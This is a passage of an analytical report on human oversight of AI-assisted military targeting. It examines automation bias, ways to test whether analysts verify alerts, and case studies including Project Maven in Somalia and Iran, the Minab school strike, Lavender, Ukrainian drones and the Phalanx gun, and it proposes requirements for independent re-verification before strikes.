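A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that designs work best when they make people verify an output independently. Long explanations may not be a good substitute. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Seeded false alerts are mistakes that supervisors plant to see whether anyone catches them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), people who had seen an automated aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. A targeting staff could plant pictures of drilling rigs labelled "launcher" and count how many the analysts accepted. The software would need to withdraw each planted alert as soon as an analyst accepted it, well before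 it reached a weapon.

To measure whether analysts check alerts, supervisors would need to plant about 180 false ones per team to have even an 80% chance of telling a team as careful as the cadets from one as credulous as the public. They would also have to plant some real alerts, because analysts might otherwise learn to pass by rejecting everything.

Capping the number of alerts per shift gives analysts time to check each one. A cap of 100 in eight hours would allow almost five minutes per alert, and 5,000 alerts a day would then require 50 analysts. Some indirect evidence comes from medicine, where Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors' likelihood of accepting a software reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. If alerts above the cap are discarded, anything important among them is still missed, but less visibly. Someone therefore has to set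 priorities and accept responsibility for the alerts that wait.

The power to refuse is the hardest remedy to test, because a formal right to refuse is of little use if exercising it harms a career. Small details of the software also affect whether people refuse. If accepting a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a written paragraph, tired people will tend to accept, so a fair design would require equal effort for both. Commanders could also stop measuring output by the number of targets accepted, and review a sample of acceptances as carefully as they review refusals.

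Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that people who work with targeting software need specialised training, Oliverio reported. The cadets' results give some reason to expect that training would help. Chapa also asked whether investigators can audit a system's decisions afterwards. They need to be able to audit what the analyst did too. A log could record which images she opened, for how long, and her own judgement before she saw the system's output. If it showed that she accepted 60 targets in 60 seconds, investigators could tell that she had not checked them.

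## Whether surveillance data stays separate from strikes

The case for leaving surveillance to machines depends on the assumption that checking a target is a separate step, and that a person looks again before anyone fires. If checking is not a separate step, a log cannot show whether an analyst did it. Several armed forces have now used automated detection in real strikes, so this assumption can be tested, although the public record is often limited.

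### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven began as a surveillance aid. In 2017, according to Newsmax, Pentagon analysts were searching drone video frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment, and Maven's engineers built software to find those objects. More than 3,000 employees of Google, then the main contractor, signed an open letter against the work in 2018. Google did not renew its contract, and Palantir took its place. The software only labelled video, so the employees were objecting mainly to how the military might use the labels.

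The labels soon reached combat units. The Pentagon introduced Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Katrina Manson's history of the project. The Maven Smart System puts detections and the order to strike on one screen. It had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 for 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the platform would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the platform and a companion system for fiscal 2027.

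Air Force Times reported that, according to Pentagon data Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then, but at that level of accuracy it would have been essential to check their identifications.

A raid in October 2019 shows how directly a detection could lead to an attack. US special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, and had most of their sensors trained on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three men in the vehicle died. The third,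 Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the broadcaster NPR that they were labourers driving home from an olive press.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. NPR reported that the military considered the vehicle hostile because it had driven on after warning shots. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but its output didn't show who was inside or why they were there, so someone had to work that out during the raid. Nobody ordered a reconnaissance mission between the alert and the attack, so a rule that required human involvement only in reconnaissance missions would not have applied.

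### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

On 18 November 2026, Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and the news outlet The Intercept published Shabibi's investigation of US strikes in Somalia. He used Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the investigation. The last row is deaths divided by strikes.

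| | Two years to December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 compares only about 9 harmful strikes with a little over 30, so chance alone could easily explain it.

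Other things changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these factors and says it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in a large sample of cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

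The timing suggests that policy explains much of the rise. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) counted 34 US strikes in the last nine months of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. Most of those months came after the change in rules but before Maven. US strikes in Somalia also rose between presidencies, from 48 in President Obama's eight years to 219 in Trump's first term, according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*.

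Maven may still have made some of the extra strikes possible, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. Shabibi's main claim is more modest, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this claim, but they don't rule out that AI helped, because looser rules could have hidden an improvement. To separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, a researcher would need to compare strikes with and without Maven's help under the same rules and in the same months, and the data for that comparison are classified.

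Palantir told the two organisations that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Their article contains no reply from the Pentagon. U.S. Africa Command generally accepts a claim of civilian harm only if the evidence makes it more likely than not, as UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* explains. The command has confirmed six civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's Arabic-language report *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. The command has admitted harm that it first denied, so its count is probably too low. Airwars depends on local reports and cannot always be sure whose weapon killed someone.

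### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of U.S. Central Command, confirmed that the military used advanced AI to process data and said that people made the final decisions on targets, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (2026). The Washington Post reported that Maven also generated and prioritised targets, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

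Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, that day. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base.

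The best-supported finding is that American forces hit the school by mistake, using outdated information. The New York Times (2026) reported this in March, citing a preliminary military inquiry, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post story in which a US official confirmed it. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target because of its past, according to Just Security, although satellite images showed that walls had separated it from the base by 2016.

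Most of what is known about AI's role in the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, and several outlets have summarised its account. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

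These accounts are not fully consistent. The targeting staff reportedly used images about seven years old that did not show the school, yet commercial images from 2018 already showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. CNN's sources described warnings inside the target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, which staff ignored for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In Bloomberg's account, however, staff waited for a warning that did not come. The two accounts could both be true if they concern different software.

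Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to the Iranian outlet ABNA24's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said in November that "we have no reason to believe" AI was involved in targeting in Iran at all, but that she needed to know for a fact. Her first statement is hard to reconcile with Cooper's, but it may be true of the school, because nobody has shown publicly that software selected it as a target.

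A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard than a court would need for a conviction. The mission reported to the UN Human Rights Council, which the White House dismissed. The Pentagon's findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent, but by mid-October the Pentagon had not published its report. Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest.

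Members of Congress have mostly asked questions. Common Dreams reported that House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified it. Three senators later asked inspectors general to examine Minab and a second case, in which a special operations command reportedly circulated false AI-generated intelligence and then aborted an interdiction. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure.

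The September hearing was about military AI in general. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), describes it as an examination of human rights and humanitarian implications. Oliverio reported Anna Mysyshyn's warning there about the approval button. The warning fits the Minab strike if the reports are right, but she was testifying about a general risk, and her testimony does not establish who approved that strike.

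If Bloomberg's account is correct, separate systems made the error worse. Information about the old base passed easily from an intelligence record to a target list, while the analyst's correction stayed in a database that the targeting staff did not use. Keeping surveillance data and strike planning in separate computer systems would therefore not provide the safeguard that the argument depends on. Somebody has to look at the target again, with access to everything that earlier observers learned about it.

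### Lavender

Israel reportedly went further in Gaza, using software to score people from surveillance data instead of finding objects. Yuval Abraham described the system, called Lavender, in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. He based his account on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to the officers, Lavender used mass-surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents. Its developers gave it the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it rated other people from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched. Being in a chat group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could raise the score. Commanders set the threshold, and at its peak the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

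The officers said staff had manually checked several hundred of the names early in the war and found that about 90% were correctly listed. The army then approved wider use of the list. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been listed wrongly. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could review the whole list in about five working weeks.

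Checking that a target is a man catches some errors, such as when a militant's wife has his phone, but it can't show whether the man is a militant. The officer also usually didn't examine the raw data that had led the system to select him as a target.

A second tool, which the officers called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a man marked as a target entered his family home. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and one officer said the army had sometimes struck a house after the target had left. Surveillance data supplied the target, the place and the moment to attack. The army did not check just before the strike whether the man was still at home or how many people were with him.

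The Israeli army rejected this description in a statement to The Guardian. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the conditions of international law and the army's own rules.

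In both accounts, the system combined intelligence about suspected militants and gave the results to people. The accounts differ on what those people did next. An officer could spend 20 seconds on each target despite a written requirement to examine targets independently, but the testimony of six anonymous officers cannot establish how common that was. The army could support its version by giving investigators the records of a random sample of strikes, including what the analyst examined and when.

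### Reconnaissance and strike drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has deliberately linked surveillance to strikes. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers the war up to early 2025, the head of a Ukrainian defence manufacturers' association describes a single chain of reconnaissance drones, strike drones and artillery under one command system. A reconnaissance drone finds and tracks a target. Small strike drones then attack it or, if it is larger, wear down the defences around it before artillery hits it.

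Reconnaissance and strike drones often share the same hardware. Ukrainian units build many of their first-person-view drones, which operators steer by live video, on a common frame that can be fitted with a camera for reconnaissance or an explosive charge for a strike. If a rule depended on the type of aircraft, a soldier could change how it applied by swapping a part.

Operators decide whether to engage. Software helps them recognise targets and navigate, and can lock on at about 1 kilometre in combat. Automatic navigation raised the share of strikes that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, because attacks could continue after jamming cut the link to the operator. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged.

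This close connection can allow a better second look than the staff at Minab apparently took. The reconnaissance crew sees the vehicle, and then the strike operator sees it through another camera as the drone approaches. The operator can steer away if there is a civilian car where the tank was. Both views are recent and at most minutes apart. But they are less independent than they seem, because the strike operator already expects to see a tank.

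The operator has less time for the second look when the drone flies the last stretch by itself. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the final kilometre in about 36 seconds. If jamming cuts the video at the start of that stretch, the operator can no longer call off the attack, even if someone walks up to the target before the drone explodes. The drone may still meet the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the operator selected the target.

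Oliverio reported from the September hearing that Ukraine had cut the time it takes to make targeting decisions from hours to minutes. A few minutes may be enough to recognise a tank in an open field, because the operator can see what matters. That pace would be a poor model for attacking a building, where the important facts are inside or in files held by someone else.

### Ship and base defences

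A warship under missile attack may not have minutes to respond. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied ships, can search for a target, track it, assess whether it is a threat and fire without further orders. In automatic mode, the crew can still stop it, so the human is on the loop. The radar's tracking data goes straight to the gun, with no reconnaissance step in between.

Navies let some guns fire at incoming missiles automatically because an operator who had to confirm each shot would often do so too late. The Earth's curvature hides a missile flying at 5 metres from a ship's radar 20 metres above the water until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, it arrives about 90 seconds later. The gun is effective over roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which the missile crosses in 5 seconds. A supersonic missile at 900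 metres a second would leave about 30 seconds from detection to impact and less than 2 seconds for the gun to hit it.

In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx against a missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen. CNN reported that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship. The crew had no time to send a drone for a closer look, and little reason to, since hardly anything except a missile approaches a warship that fast and that low. Such a target can largely be identified from its radar track alone, unlike a vehicle on a road at night.

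The Phalanx gun has hit friendly forces by mistake. During an Iraqi missile attack in February 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, USS *Jarrett*, took the chaff for a target, and several of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both aviators ejected and survived. The design left nobody time to check an alert, so the crews could have prevented these accidents only beforehand, by limiting where the gun could fire or by keeping it off until the aircraft was clear.

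Bases use similar weapons against rockets, but automatic fire helps only if the incoming threat is detected. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The US Army's investigation found that allied forces had intercepted most of the attacks but that this drone "went undetected", according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. Without a track, neither a person nor an automatic system could have fired at it. A surviving officer has complained that the post had no dedicated protection against drones.

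### The cases compared

| Case | What the system detected or recorded | Second look | Who approved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barisha, 2019 | A vehicle that people had missed | Warning shots, according to the military | The ground commander | Not public, but during a raid |
| Somalia, 2017 to 2019 | People and vehicles in drone video | Not public | Officers at lower levels than before | Not public |
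| Minab, 2026 | A building with an outdated military label | No review by a civilian-harm team; warnings to re-verify reportedly ignored | People, according to Cooper; names not public | Target preparation reportedly cut from hours to minutes |
| Lavender, officers' account | People who resembled known militants | Often a check that the target was a man | Intelligence officers and commanders | About 20 seconds for the check |
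| Lavender, army's account | Cross-referenced intelligence | An independent examination by an analyst | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ukrainian drones | Vehicles, soldiers and positions | Live video from the strike drone, unless jamming cuts it | The operator or commander | Minutes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | A fast track approaching the ship | None | The crew, in advance, by switching it on | Seconds |

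In every case a person approved the attack in some sense, so we can infer little from an approval about how well anyone checked the target. Differences in how well people checked are only partly due to the time they had. The Ukrainian operator has minutes but sees the target as it is now. The planners of the Iran campaign were aiming at a building that had been in place for years, but they apparently did not use a current image of it.

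### What keeps an alert apart from an attack

An army can easily keep surveillance formally separate from strikes. UN negotiators have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons, but according to Bot Mutiny it would not cover Maven, because the draft definition requires one system both to select and to strike a target. An army could stay outside that definition by keeping a detector and a missile in separate systems with an officer between them, even if the officer only passed on coordinates.

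The first is a fresh observation: someone should look at the target again after the alert or database entry, close enough in time to the attack that the facts are unlikely to have changed. For a vehicle, that may mean live video. For a man whom an alert has placed at home, it means checking that he is still there. For a building, an image from the past month might be enough, with another check for people nearby on the day of the attack.

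Checking fixed targets against recent images takes a manageable amount of time. If analysts spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 250 hours, or five hours each for 50 analysts. A staff could do most of it before a campaign because the targets' locations rarely change. It would still need enough satellites and cloudless days to obtain the images, and people who can recognize a school from above.

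Positive identification means reaching a required level of certainty that an object is a lawful target before attacking it. This takes a second source that is independent of the first and capable of revealing the particular mistake. At Minab, a second officer who consulted the same database would have found the same wrong label. The House bill's check against a non-AI source might not have helped either, because a record that people had written years earlier would count as one. A public map or the school's own publicity could have revealed the error.

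Software can help look for such conflicts. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomalies. Palantir has reportedly added a tool since Minab that looks for reasons to disqualify a target and has already found some anomalies. Such tools would be most useful in addition to an analyst's check. If officers assume that the software has caught every old record, they may repeat the mistake that Central Command's staff reportedly made.

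The last requirement is that, before an attack, a named person records what the target is, the date of the newest image, which independent source agrees, and why the attack should go ahead. In March, people briefed on the Minab inquiry still did not know who had failed to verify the data, according to The New York Times. With a proper record, they would have known on the first day. If the record also included whether AI had helped to find the target, investigators with access could make the comparison that was impossible for Somalia.

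These requirements work only if missing information stops the process. Staff could apparently ignore the reported warnings at Minab. Software could instead block staff from sending a building to a weapons crew as a target until somebody had entered a recent image and a second source. A commander would need the power to override the block, because a mobile launcher may fire while staff are looking for another source. Commanders should have to enter their name and a reason for each override, so that reviewers can see whether they use it only for launchers or for all targets.

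Weapons like the Phalanx can't meet any of these requirements during an attack. Their crews have to set limits in advance, such as the directions the gun may fire in and the speeds that count as a threat, and switch off automatic mode when the danger has passed. This is acceptable at sea because few harmless objects there behave like an incoming missile. The same setting would be much more dangerous near an airport or against slow drones that resemble light aircraft.
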